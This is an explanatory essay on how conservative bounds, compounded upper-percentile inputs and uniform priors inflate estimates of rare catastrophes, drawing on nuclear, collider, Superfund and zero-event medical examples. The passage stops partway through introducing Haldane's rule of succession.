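# How conservative bounds and uniform priors inflate estimates of rare catastrophes

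## Upper bounds, best estimates and prior distributions

Estimates of rare catastrophes are probabilities for disasters that have seldom or never happened, from the meltdown of a particular reactor to the extinction of humanity. Regulators use them to set limits, and researchers use them to decide which dangers deserve attention. Because there are few past cases to count, assessors have to rely largely on assumptions, and two common practices tend to raise the result. One is to make conservative assumptions, deliberately choosing inputs that err on the side of more danger. The other is to represent ignorance about an input by spreading probability evenly over a range of values. Both practices have their uses, but both can produce a figure many times higher than the evidence warrants, which is especially misleading when readers take it for a prediction.

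### One reactor, three figures

The Surry Power Station in Virginia shows how far apart the figures for a single disaster can lie. In NUREG-1150 (1990), a study of five American nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated how often an earthquake would damage a reactor core there. With hazard estimates from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, it obtained this result:

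| Figure | Core damage per year from earthquakes | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.000015 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Mean | 0.00012 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 95th percentile | 0.00044 | 1 in 2,300 |

All three figures describe one probability distribution. The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the interpretive part of the study, explains that nobody can calculate a core damage frequency with certainty, so a distribution is the best way to characterise it.

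An upper bound is a value that the assessor argues the true figure does not exceed, often with a stated confidence. The 95th percentile is an upper bound with 95% confidence. *Analysis of core damage frequency*, a companion report on accidents that begin inside the plant, uses the term "upper bound" for the same percentile. The true frequency is as likely to lie above the median as below it.

The mean is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by their probabilities, and is the right figure for a bet on whether the disaster will happen. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the frequency of core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The probability of core damage next year is then the mean, 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.00011, which is about eleven times the median. A "best estimate" is the probability one would act on given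 all the evidence, so the term refers to the mean unless someone names the median.

At Surry the mean is eight times the median because a small probability of high frequencies raises it. The published percentiles closely fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. In a lognormal this wide, about 85% of the probability lies below the mean, so the best estimate, which is the mean, is probably higher than the true frequency. The mean is also sensitive to disagreement about extreme cases. When NRC substituted hazard estimates from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, the median fell by a factor of about 2.5 and the mean by nearly 5.

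Comparing one study's median with another's mean leads to mistakes. The older Reactor Safety Study reported a median frequency of 0.000046 a year for accidents that begin inside the plant. NUREG-1150 has a median of 0.000023 and a mean of 0.00004. The median halved, but a reader who compared the old median with the new mean would see a fall of only 13%.

### What a bound can settle

Suppose a regulator permits core damage from earthquakes at a frequency of up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The upper bound at Surry, 1 in 2,300, is below that limit, so the regulator can be at least 95% confident that the plant complies without knowing the true frequency. Bounds are convenient because an assessor can often establish one with crude methods, and if even the upper bound is acceptable, the decision doesn't require a more precise estimate.

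The debate about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven shows what happens when people expect more from a bound than this. Before RHIC began its experiments, physicists considered whether it might create a negatively charged strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could start a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Two groups derived bounds on the risk from the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

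Adrian Kent reviewed the results in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). For a ten-year run of the collider, the bounds based on the Moon's survival ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 2 in 100 billion, depending on how conservative the assumptions were. The highest bound is 500,000 times the lowest, though both concern the same event. Kent points out that all of these bounds are consistent with a true risk of zero, and that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. The other group's main bound, based on the rate of supernovae, was 2 in 100 million. Multiplying this by a world population of 6 billion gives 120 deaths. If the bound holds, the expected number of deaths is at most 120, so reporting that the collider "would kill 120 people on average" would mistake an upper bound for a best estimate.

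Kent judges whether a bound is reassuring enough by itself by asking whether one would be happy to proceed if the risk were known to equal it. A bound that fails this test does not show that the experiment is dangerous, since better evidence might lower the bound a thousandfold. Kent thought that the RHIC bounds failed, because nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He left open whether the theoretical arguments were reassuring enough without the bounds.

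A bound also depends on the argument behind it. In another paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent points out that deriving a bound from data always requires theoretical hypotheses, and that confidence in those hypotheses has to match the confidence claimed for the bound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg take this further in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). The supernova argument gives a bound of 2 in a billion per year of operation, but the chance that a scientific argument contains a mistake, called model uncertainty, may be far greater than that. If it were one in a million, the risk could be as high as one in a million times the probability of disaster given that the argument fails, and the original bound would no longer cover it. The NRC gives a similar warning about core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 a year, because its analysis may leave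 out some kinds of accident, and the error bars would not reflect the omission.

### One input known only to lie below 1%

The Surry engineers had a distribution to work with, but an assessor often has only a bound on an input and must supply the distribution. For example, an assessor might know only that the chance of a certain valve sticking is below 1%. To calculate a mean, the assessor needs a prior, the probability distribution a person holds before taking the evidence in question into account.

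A uniform prior gives equal probability to intervals of equal width. A uniform prior from 0 to 1% has a mean and median of 0.5%.

A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to each factor of ten within a stated range. It cannot start at zero, since there are infinitely many factors of ten between zero and any other number, so let it run from one in a million to 1%. That range contains four factors of ten, and each gets 25%. With *a* for the lower end and *b* for the upper, the two averages are:

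- mean = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*) = (0.01 − 0.000001) / ln(10,000) = 0.009999 / 9.21 ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11%
- median = √(*a* × *b*) = √(0.000001 × 0.01) = 0.0001, or 0.01%

With the same knowledge about the valve, an assessor who chooses the uniform prior gets a best estimate 4.6 times as high as one who chooses the log-uniform prior. The next table shows how much each factor-of-ten range contributes to the two means.

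| Chance that the valve sticks | Uniform: probability | Uniform: share of mean | Log-uniform: probability | Log-uniform: share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 90% | 99% | 25% | 90% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 25% | 9% |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 25% | 0.9% |
| Below 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 25% | 0.09% |

Values in the top factor of ten of the range account for most of the mean under both priors. The uniform prior puts nearly all its probability there. The log-uniform prior puts only a quarter there, but those values are so much larger than the rest that they still supply nine tenths of the mean. Lowering the upper end of the range to 0.1% would therefore divide the uniform mean by ten and the log-uniform mean by about 7.5.

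The lower end also affects the mean, though less strongly. Moving it from one in a million to one in a billion cuts the log-uniform mean from 0.11% to 0.06% and the median from 0.01% to 0.0003%. An assessor could make the mean as small as desired by pushing the lower end far enough towards zero. A log-uniform prior can understate a risk as easily as a uniform one can overstate it, so its lower end needs a justification too.

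### "Uniform" on which scale?

A uniform prior expresses an opinion, though it may look like the absence of one. Anyone who adopts it for the valve claims to be 90% confident that the chance of sticking exceeds 0.1% and 99% confident that it exceeds 0.01%, but knowing that the chance is below 1% does not support either claim.

The difficulty is that equal steps on one scale are unequal steps on another. The log-uniform prior is itself uniform, on the scale of the logarithm. People also state small risks as "1 in N", and an assessor could just as well spread probability evenly over N. With one in a million and 1% as the ends each time, the results are as follows:

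| Equal probability for equal steps in | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The probability | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Its logarithm | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| N, in "1 in N" | 0.0009% | 0.0002% |

The highest mean is more than 500 times the lowest, though each comes from treating all values "equally". Using odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not) instead of probability makes little difference below 1%, where the two almost coincide, but it matters at higher probabilities. For an event with a probability somewhere below 99%, an even spread over the probability has a median of 49.5%. An even spread over the odds, which run from 0 to 99, has a median of 49.5 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

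A person with no information about a probability has none about its logarithm or its odds either, but no distribution can be uniform on all three scales. Choosing a scale is therefore a substantive assumption, and it affects later steps, such as using a uniform prior to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

The best-known rule for avoiding this problem, due to Harold Jeffreys, gives the same prior whichever scale one starts from. For the valve, that prior has a mean of about 0.33%. The rule bases the prior on how informative a planned set of observations would be at each value of the input. This makes the choice of prior consistent but, unlike failure records for similar valves, adds no knowledge of valves.

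### Measuring inflation

Inflation is the factor by which a stated risk exceeds the best estimate that the same evidence supports. Giving the 95th percentile at Surry as the expected frequency of core damage from earthquakes inflates that frequency by a factor of 3.7 (0.00044 / 0.00012). For the valve, stating the bound of 1% as the estimate inflates the risk by a factor of 2 if the evidence supports a uniform prior, and by a factor of 9 if it supports a log-uniform one. If an assessment multiplies several independent inputs, each at its upper bound, their inflation factors multiply too.

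The factor compares an estimate with the mean. Surry's mean is eight times its median, so even a correct best estimate would look eight times too high if compared with the median. A factor below 1 means the estimate is too low. For example, giving the Surry median as the expected risk understates that risk by a factor of eight.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who has to guess the chance of a caldera-forming eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about supervolcanoes, thinks a very low number would be overconfident, and settles on 5%. The scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is 700 times too high. Titotal calls this "humility bias". Not all of the error is inflation as defined here, which compares estimates based on the same evidence, because Ed had not seen the geology.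 But he did know that no such eruption has happened there in the history of the United States, and he did not use that fact. He treated 5% as a floor because he knew so little, and would have done the same for almost any unfamiliar disaster.

### Caution and the cost of error

It is reasonable to worry more about underestimating a collider's danger than overestimating it, because an overestimate loses time and some knowledge while an underestimate could lead to total loss. Kent accounts for this asymmetry by setting a stricter limit on acceptable risk, which does not require him to raise his estimate of the probability. British policy on radioactive waste called for continued efforts to reduce risk until it was below one in a million a year, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent argues that the same standard, scaled up to the world's population, requires a catastrophe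 risk far below 1 in 10^15 a year, and that counting future generations would tighten the limit by another factor of ten million. He concedes that these limits leave out the benefits of the research and might be too strict under some forms of cost-benefit analysis.

The same separation works for ordinary decisions. Suppose the sticking valve would cause a loss of $10 billion, and protection against it costs $30 million. At a probability of 0.11%, the expected loss is about $11 million, so someone who weighs losses in proportion to their size would not buy the protection. A decision-maker who thinks the loss would be three times as bad as its dollar value suggests, perhaps because it would ruin a whole region, can count it as $30 billion. The expected loss is then about $33 million, and the protection is worth buying. Using 1% instead of 0.11% would also have favoured buying it, but this has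 the same effect as counting the loss at about nine times its size, even though nobody chose that weight. An official who then adds her own safety margin applies caution twice without knowing it.

A high percentile can still be the right number to report when it will be used directly as a plan. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), which deals with consumer sales, treats the choice of a single forecast as a decision that depends on how errors are penalized. The mean is best when the penalty grows with the square of the error, the median when it grows in proportion to the error, and some other percentile when shortfalls and excesses carry different penalties. Under the loss function in *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions* (2020), the 95th percentile is best when an underestimate is penalized 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same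 size (0.95 / 0.05). A shop that must not run out of stock might reasonably order on that basis, but an analyst who plans to multiply the estimate by the size of a loss needs the mean.

The kind of estimate needed depends on how it will be used. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, observe that insurance may require an accurate probability, while agreement that a problem matters may need only a bound that everyone accepts. They also warn that policy makers and the media often take one end of a range as the prediction. One of their examples is an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7%. They argue that such a high upper bound is a reason to give the risk more attention, and that the width of the range is no excuse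 for ignoring it. That is a fair argument for studying the risk and for taking precautions that would be worthwhile even at much lower probabilities, but it doesn't support using 7% as the yearly chance of war.

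## Cancer risk from pollution: multiplying upper bounds

Estimates of cancer risk from pollution are usually the product of multiple inputs, and regulators have often chosen cautious values for several of them at once. The best-studied examples come from Superfund, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Much of the evidence dates from the 1990s, when Congress was considering bills that would have required EPA to calculate risks from average values too.

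### How a site gets its risk figure

EPA's method estimates the extra chance that a person exposed at the site will develop cancer at some point in life. For contaminated drinking water, the calculation is:

risk = (concentration × daily intake × days per year × years) / (body weight × days in a lifetime) × potency

Everything before the potency gives an average daily dose per kilogram of body weight. The potency, which EPA calls a slope factor, converts that dose into a probability of cancer. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, list the values an analyst would use for an adult whose groundwater contains the solvent trichloroethylene:

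| Input | Value in the assessment | Degree of caution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Upper confidence limit on the mean, or the highest measurement if that is lower | 95th percentile | Varies by site |
| Water drunk per day | 2 litres | About the 90th percentile | 1.4 litres |
| Days of exposure per year | 350 to 365 | Upper bound | Not given |
| Years of exposure | 30 | About the 95th percentile | 9 |
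| Potency | Upper bound | May include safety factors of 10 or 100 | Not given |

EPA calls the result the "reasonable maximum exposure". Replacing only the water intake and the years of exposure with their averages would divide the estimated risk by 4.8. Because the inputs are conservative to different degrees, nobody can tell from the final figure how conservative it is overall.

Analysts also assumed that people would live on any site where houses could one day stand. This assumption does not appear in the formula, but it amounts to setting the probability that people will live there to 1.

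Under EPA guidance from 1991, an estimated lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 generally led to a cleanup. For estimates between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, officials could choose to clean up but had to explain why.

### Why four 95th percentiles make a 99.95th

Compounded conservatism is the extra caution that results from combining several conservative inputs. It is easiest to calculate when the inputs are independent and lognormal with the same spread. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of each input's natural logarithm, and suppose an analyst multiplies *n* inputs, each at its 95th percentile.

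On the logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition. Each 95th percentile lies 1.645*σ* above its median, so the analyst's figure lies 1.645*nσ* above the median of the product. The spread of the product grows more slowly. Variances of independent inputs add, so its standard deviation is *σ*√*n*. Dividing the distance by the spread gives the position of the analyst's figure in the distribution of the product:

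*z* = 1.645*nσ* / (*σ*√*n*) = 1.645√*n*

For two inputs, *z* is 2.33, which corresponds to the 99th percentile. The last two columns below also assume that each input's 95th percentile is three times its median.

| Inputs at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher | Multiple of the product's own 95th percentile | Multiple of the product's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
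| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 4.0 | 14 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 9.0 | 33 |

The product overshoots because a high value of one input usually coincides with ordinary values of the others. The chance in the last row is still higher than 0.05 to the fourth power, or 1 in 160,000, which is the chance that all four inputs exceed their 95th percentiles together. The product can also get that high if two inputs are extreme and the others only moderately high.

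Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls the effect "creeping safety" and measures it by the shift in percentile. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, adds a second measure, *F*, the analyst's figure divided by the same percentile of the full risk distribution. The table's fourth column gives *F* for the 95th percentile. In this simple case, *F* equals *k* to the power (*n* − √*n*), where *k* is the ratio of each input's 95th percentile to its median.

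The percentile can stay the same while *F* changes greatly. If each input's 95th percentile were ten times its median instead of three times, four inputs would still produce the 99.95th percentile, but *F* would rise from 9 to 100.

Real inputs rarely have equal spreads, and compounding weakens when one of them is much more uncertain than the rest. The general formula is:

*z* = 1.645 × (sum of the *σ*s) / √(sum of the *σ*²s)

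If one of two inputs is five times as spread out as the other, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives only about the 97th percentile of the product. The wide input accounts for nearly all the variation, so using a conservative value for the narrow one adds little.

If high values tend to occur together, a combination of them is less far-fetched. Four equally spread inputs with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair give the 98th percentile instead of the 99.95th, and perfectly correlated inputs do not compound at all. Negative correlation makes the combination even less likely. Heavy people tend to eat larger meals, for example, so an analyst who combined the largest meals with the lowest body weight would describe almost nobody.

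These conditions explain why Cullen, who also examined five published simulation analyses, found dramatic compounding in some cases and less in others.

### Adding upper bounds across chemicals

Many sites contain several carcinogens, and an assessor may add their upper bounds to get a total. Adding inflates much less than multiplying.

Suppose a site has ten chemicals, each with a mean risk of 1.25 in a million and a 95th percentile of 3 in a million. The upper bounds add up to 30 in a million and the means to 12.5 in a million, so the sum of the upper bounds is 2.4 times the best estimate, the same factor as for a single chemical. However many chemicals an assessor adds, the total is never inflated by a larger factor than the most inflated term. Multiplying ten inputs that are each 2.4 times too high, however, would inflate the result by 2.4 to the tenth power, or more than 6,000 times.

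If the ten risks are independent lognormals, the chance that the true total reaches 30 in a million, the sum of the upper bounds, is well under 1 in 1,000. But that sum is less than twice the total's own 95th percentile, which is about 18 in a million, so its percentile alone would make it look far more cautious than it is. The risks may also not be independent. Potency estimates often rely on animal experiments, and if people are as sensitive to one chemical as its upper bound allows, they may be as sensitive to the others. With perfect correlation, 30 in a million would be exactly the 95th percentile of the total.

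### Comparisons with simulated risks

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids compounding by using a whole distribution for each input. The computer draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. An analyst can then read the mean, median and 95th percentile of the risk from the results.

Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, compared this method with the standard calculation at a real Superfund site. From 1955 to 1977, a capacitor factory in South Carolina discharged waste containing polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which reached Lake Hartwell and built up in its fish. Simon worked for EPA but did the study in a private capacity, so his point estimate follows the agency's method without being its official figure for the site. It assumes that a person weighing 70 kg eats 46 meals of fish a year for 30 years,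 each of 357 g and containing 7 mg of PCBs per kilogram:

(7 × 0.357 × 46 × 30) / (70 × 25,550) × 2.0 ≈ 0.0039

The simulation ran 10,000 iterations, using a local survey of anglers for meal size and frequency.

| Estimate for people eating fish from Lake Hartwell | Lifetime cancer risk |
|---|---|
| Point estimate, 30 years of exposure | 0.0039 |
| Point estimate, 9 years of exposure | 0.0012 |
| Simulation, 95th percentile | 0.0027 |
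| Simulation, median | 0.00022 |

The 30-year point estimate is about 18 times the simulated median but only 1.4 times the simulated 95th percentile. Conservative assumptions compounded little because the estimate used high values only for the concentration and the years of exposure, and survey averages for meal size and frequency.

The assumption that contamination would stay constant mattered more. Modelling for the site suggested that PCB levels in fish would rise for about three years and then fall to negligible levels within 20, as clean sediment covered the contaminated lake bed. When Simon included this decline, the risk fell to roughly a tenth of the other estimates. The ordinary simulation had used the same assumption as the point estimate, so its result was too high for a reason unrelated to multiplying percentiles. The survey may also have exaggerated the risk, because it covered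 only 52 anglers, one of whom reported eating 1.2 kg of fish at a sitting.

Dawoud and Purucker (1996), in *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models*, tested EPA's default exposure values rather than values from a particular site. For chemical carcinogens, the defaults gave results 1.3 to 3.3 times the simulated 95th percentile, depending on whether people swallowed, inhaled or touched the contaminated water or soil. The factor for drinking groundwater was 1.6. Caution about the other inputs added little in that case because years of exposure accounted for 77% of the variation.

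Across all the cases they examined, including radioactive substances and chemicals with effects other than cancer, the factor ranged from 0.7 to 7.2. At the low end, for skin contact with contaminated soil, the default lay near the 92.5th percentile, still within EPA's goal of protecting 90 to 95% of exposed people. The factor was highest for adults swallowing soil because the inputs differed. EPA assumed that adults swallow 100 mg of soil a day, all of it contaminated. The simulation used at most 50 mg, at most half of it contaminated, so even its most extreme adult swallowed only a quarter of the contaminated soil that EPA assumed.

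The factors are much larger when the comparison is with average inputs. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, recalculated risks at 141 Superfund sites using mean values for concentration, years of exposure and ingestion rates. The EPA figures were 27 times as high, and with mean values more than 40% of the sites that required cleanup would have moved into the range where cleanup is discretionary. For 67 sites with data on average concentrations, Viscusi and Hamilton found that using mean inputs reduced the average of the sites' highest ingestion risks from 0.038 to 0.0019, and the share of sites above the 1 in 10,000 threshold from 94% to 54%.

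The factor of 27 is consistent with Simon's factor of 1.4 because the two compare EPA's figure with different benchmarks. The mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means, so a calculation from mean inputs comes close to a best estimate for an average person. Reading EPA's figure as that best estimate inflates the risk by a factor of roughly 27. Simon's 1.4 measures how far the figure exceeds a deliberately high percentile.

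Burmaster and Harris (1993) argue in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* that EPA's guidance led to much stricter cleanups than its stated goal required. That goal was for no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed to face a risk above the target. The simulations also show EPA's figures overshooting this goal, but mostly by a few times at most. The rest of the gap between EPA's figures and the averages comes from the choice to protect highly exposed people.

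These comparisons all used EPA's value for potency. If that value is ten times the best estimate for a chemical, the total inflation is ten times what the comparisons show.

### The case for high figures

The strongest reason for using high exposure values is that some people are highly exposed. At Lake Hartwell, 46 of the 52 anglers typically ate the fish about twice a month, but the other six ate it about 15 times a month, roughly four times as often as the point estimate assumed. Dawoud and Purucker accept that national defaults do not suit places with unusual habits, and give fish consumption among Native Americans as an example. A limit based on average consumption would expose heavy fish eaters to several times the permitted risk.

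For inputs that vary from person to person, a high percentile is therefore appropriate for estimating the risk to someone with heavy exposure. The result is too high if a reader takes it as the risk to a typical resident, or multiplies it by the whole local population to predict the number of cancers. The upper bound on potency is different because it mainly reflects uncertainty about the chemical.

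Another defence is that assessments leave hazards out. Superfund guidelines did not account for chemicals that are more harmful in combination, because data were lacking. Such combinations could matter most for people near many sources of pollution. Around Superfund sites, Viscusi and Hamilton counted an average of 11.4 polluting facilities within a mile for minority residents and 6.3 for white residents. *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative? Revising the Revisionists* (1989) questions whether risk assessments are systematically conservative, and whether it would be so harmful if they were.

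Omitted hazards justify a safety margin, but multiplying upper bounds is a poor way to set its size. The margin grows with the number and spread of the inputs, which are unrelated to the number of hazards left out. A site with one well-studied chemical could get a larger margin than a site with twenty poorly understood ones.

The margin is also hard for decision-makers to see. According to *Perils of Prudence*, an article on EPA's cancer assessments, the agency's policy makers usually received only a "plausible upper bound" and rarely saw the range of plausible estimates or the most likely estimate.

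### How caution changes the order of risks

Inflated risk estimates can lead a regulator to clean up the wrong sites first, because some estimates are inflated more than others, depending on how they were made. Suppose two sites have the same best-estimate risk, but an analyst sets two inputs at their 95th percentiles for the first site and four for the second. With the spreads used in the table above, the second site would appear almost six times as dangerous as the first.

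Nuclear engineers face the same problem. El-Shanawany (2014), in *Understanding Relative Risk*, describes a hypothetical plant with two independent safety systems, each with a best-estimate failure probability of 1 in 1,000. A cautious analyst uses 1 in 100 for both. For 12 hours a year, one system is out of service for maintenance.

| | Both systems available | One under maintenance | Share of yearly risk from maintenance |
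|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 58% |
| Cautious estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 12% |

The analyst was equally cautious about both systems, but the calculation for normal operation multiplies two cautious inputs, while the one for maintenance uses only one. The cautious model therefore overstates the danger by a factor of 100 in normal operation and only ten during maintenance. Although every probability in it is too high, it understates how much more dangerous the plant becomes during maintenance. A manager relying on it would think that maintenance contributes little to the danger, when it accounts for more than half.

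Misplaced caution can make a plant less safe. The British nuclear industry's guide, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), describes a plant that overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep the door shut when fuel was present. When operators tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the system. The guide also warns that inspecting and maintaining unnecessary safety equipment can expose workers to more radiation than the equipment prevents. It gives an example of too little caution as well. Despite two known fires at a facility in ten years, one safety assessment put the frequency at 1 in 10,000 a year, on the argument that new precautions would prevent any more. The record alone suggested one fire every five years.

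The assumption about future residents had a similar effect on priorities at Superfund sites. Viscusi and Hamilton found that 126 of 145 sites had a lifetime risk of at least 1 in 10,000 by EPA's calculations. Leaving out people who might one day move onto a site reduced the number to 86. The 40 sites that dropped out accounted for only about three of the 713 cancers expected over 30 years at the 126 sites. The cancer count assumed current land use, so it excluded future residents and doesn't show that their risk is negligible. A better method would multiply the risk to a future resident by the probability that someone will live on the site.

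The number of people exposed matters even more for setting priorities. In the full sample of 150 sites, one site in Sunnyvale, California, accounted for 652 of the 731 expected cancers, while the median site accounted for 0.017. EPA's figure for an individual's risk does not depend on whether thousands of people are exposed at a site or nobody is.

### Simulation and a simpler rule

EPA historically relied on point estimates, according to a workshop report by the agency, but in May 1997 it adopted a policy of accepting Monte Carlo and similar methods if assessors present adequate supporting data. Simon describes draft Superfund guidance from 1999 in which the median of the simulated risks could serve as the central estimate and the 95th percentile as the reasonable maximum. A regulator who wants to protect 95% of exposed people can then choose that level directly instead of approximating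 it with a series of cautious inputs.

A simulation is only as accurate as its input distributions, and assessors often lack the data to specify them. For nuclear safety analysis, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum suggests instead setting about two inputs near their 95th percentiles and using means for the rest. With four independent lognormal inputs like those in the earlier table, this gives about the 98th percentile of the product, compared with the 99.95th when all four are set at their 95th percentiles. This rule is for deliberately cautious analyses. For probabilistic safety assessments, which estimate how likely accidents are, the Forum recommends best estimates for every input.

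## Events that have never happened: what a uniform prior predicts

Assessors at Superfund sites could measure contaminant concentrations and count meals of fish, but for many feared disasters the only data are years in which the disaster did not happen. Dividing zero events by the number of years gives a risk of zero, which hardly anyone believes, so statisticians have devised rules that give a small positive number instead. The size of that number depends largely on the prior.

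### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest of these rules comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, each with the same unknown probability *p*. Laplace gave *p* a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The chance of *n* uneventful trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so after the trials each value of *p* has a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that the event occurs on the next trial is the weighted mean of *p*:

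∫₀¹ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = [1 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))] / [1 / (*n* + 1)] = 1 / (*n* + 2)

After eight trials without the event, the estimated chance of it happening on the next trial is 1 in 10. After 1,000, it is 1 in 1,002. The formula adds two imaginary trials to the observed ones, one with the event and one without. Forecasters call the imaginary event a "virtual success", a term they also use for disasters.

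A uniform prior gives a proper best estimate if it describes what the observer knew beforehand. It rarely does for a feared disaster, because a uniform prior from 0 to 1 implies a 50% chance that the disaster's probability is above 50%.

### The rule of three

Doctors often use a different formula. If none of *n* patients has suffered a complication, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. This is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

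(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without the event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 333, three times Laplace's estimate. Laplace's rule estimates the probability of the event on the next trial, which requires a prior. The rule of three uses no prior and finds the risk above which a record with no events would have less than a 5% chance. With a uniform prior, the bound is also close to the 95th percentile of the posterior distribution. With other priors, the best estimate can be far lower while the bound stays the same.

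Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, and called 3/*n* the "maximum risk". Evaluators can use the same bound when an AI system passes every test. The bound becomes misleading when people treat it as a rate. Drug-safety guidance tells companies to use 3/*n* to assign frequencies to certain side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some effects look more common than they are. For example, a side effect that occurred in one of 1,500 trial patients has an observed frequency of 1 in 1,500, but one that occurred in none of them would be assigned a frequency of 1 in 500.

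Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much a realistic prior can change the estimate. In their example, an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 0.6%. Both figures exceed the old agent's risk, although all the evidence about the new one is favourable.

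Winkler and colleagues start instead from a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. This prior is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding 167 patients without a reaction gives an estimate of 0.042/195, or 0.022%. The rule-of-three bound is about 80 times this estimate, and Laplace's figure is about 27 times it.

The estimate of 0.022% depends on how firmly the doctor holds the prior. If the prior carried a hundred times as much weight, the estimate would be 0.14%. But a clean record can only lower the estimate, so a doctor who starts with a mean of 0.15% cannot end up above it. To reach 0.6%, the doctor must have thought the new agent much more dangerous than the old one before anybody had tried it.

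Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, offer hospitals a quick alternative. They estimate the risk as 2/(5*n*), where *n* is the number of patients. This approximates a method from Quigley and Revie's *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (2011) that minimises the largest expected error. In one example, a hospital changes its treatment of sepsis and then has no preventable deaths among 50 patients, while a national audit put the risk at 1%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%. Their formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the change reduced the risk. This is weak evidence, because at a risk of 1% there would still be a 60% chance of no preventable deaths among 50 patients. Although the formula gives an estimate rather than a bound, it still depends only on the number of patients.

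A cautious bound can also make a danger look smaller. A researcher who co-wrote the contrast-agent paper had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The screening programme had until then given about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate. The rule-of-three bound put that rate high, which made the chance of illness only about 2%. A best estimate of the rate, based on expert advice and the 13,000 results, made the chance 5%.

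### One thousand quiet trials under three priors

Suppose technicians have carried out a hazardous procedure 1,000 times without an accident. With a uniform prior, the chance of an accident next time is 1 in 1,002.

Now take a log-uniform prior from one in a billion to one. It weights each value of *p* by 1/*p*, which cancels the *p* in the top half of Laplace's formula:

mean = ∫ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ d*p* / ∫ ((1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ / *p*) d*p*

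The top integral is about 1/1,001. The bottom one is about ln(10⁹) − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or 20.72 − 7.49 = 13.23. The mean is therefore 1 / (1,001 × 13.23), or about 1 in 13,000. The clean record nearly rules out risks far above 1 in 1,000 but hardly affects the six factors of ten below that. Raising the lower end of the range to one in a million gives a mean of 1 in 6,300, and lowering it to one in a trillion gives 1 in 20,000.

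Both priors assume that an accident is possible. The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule in 1932 that allows for the alternative, as Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, recount. It puts half the probability on "impossible" and spreads the other half uniformly from 0 to 1. The calculation has three steps:

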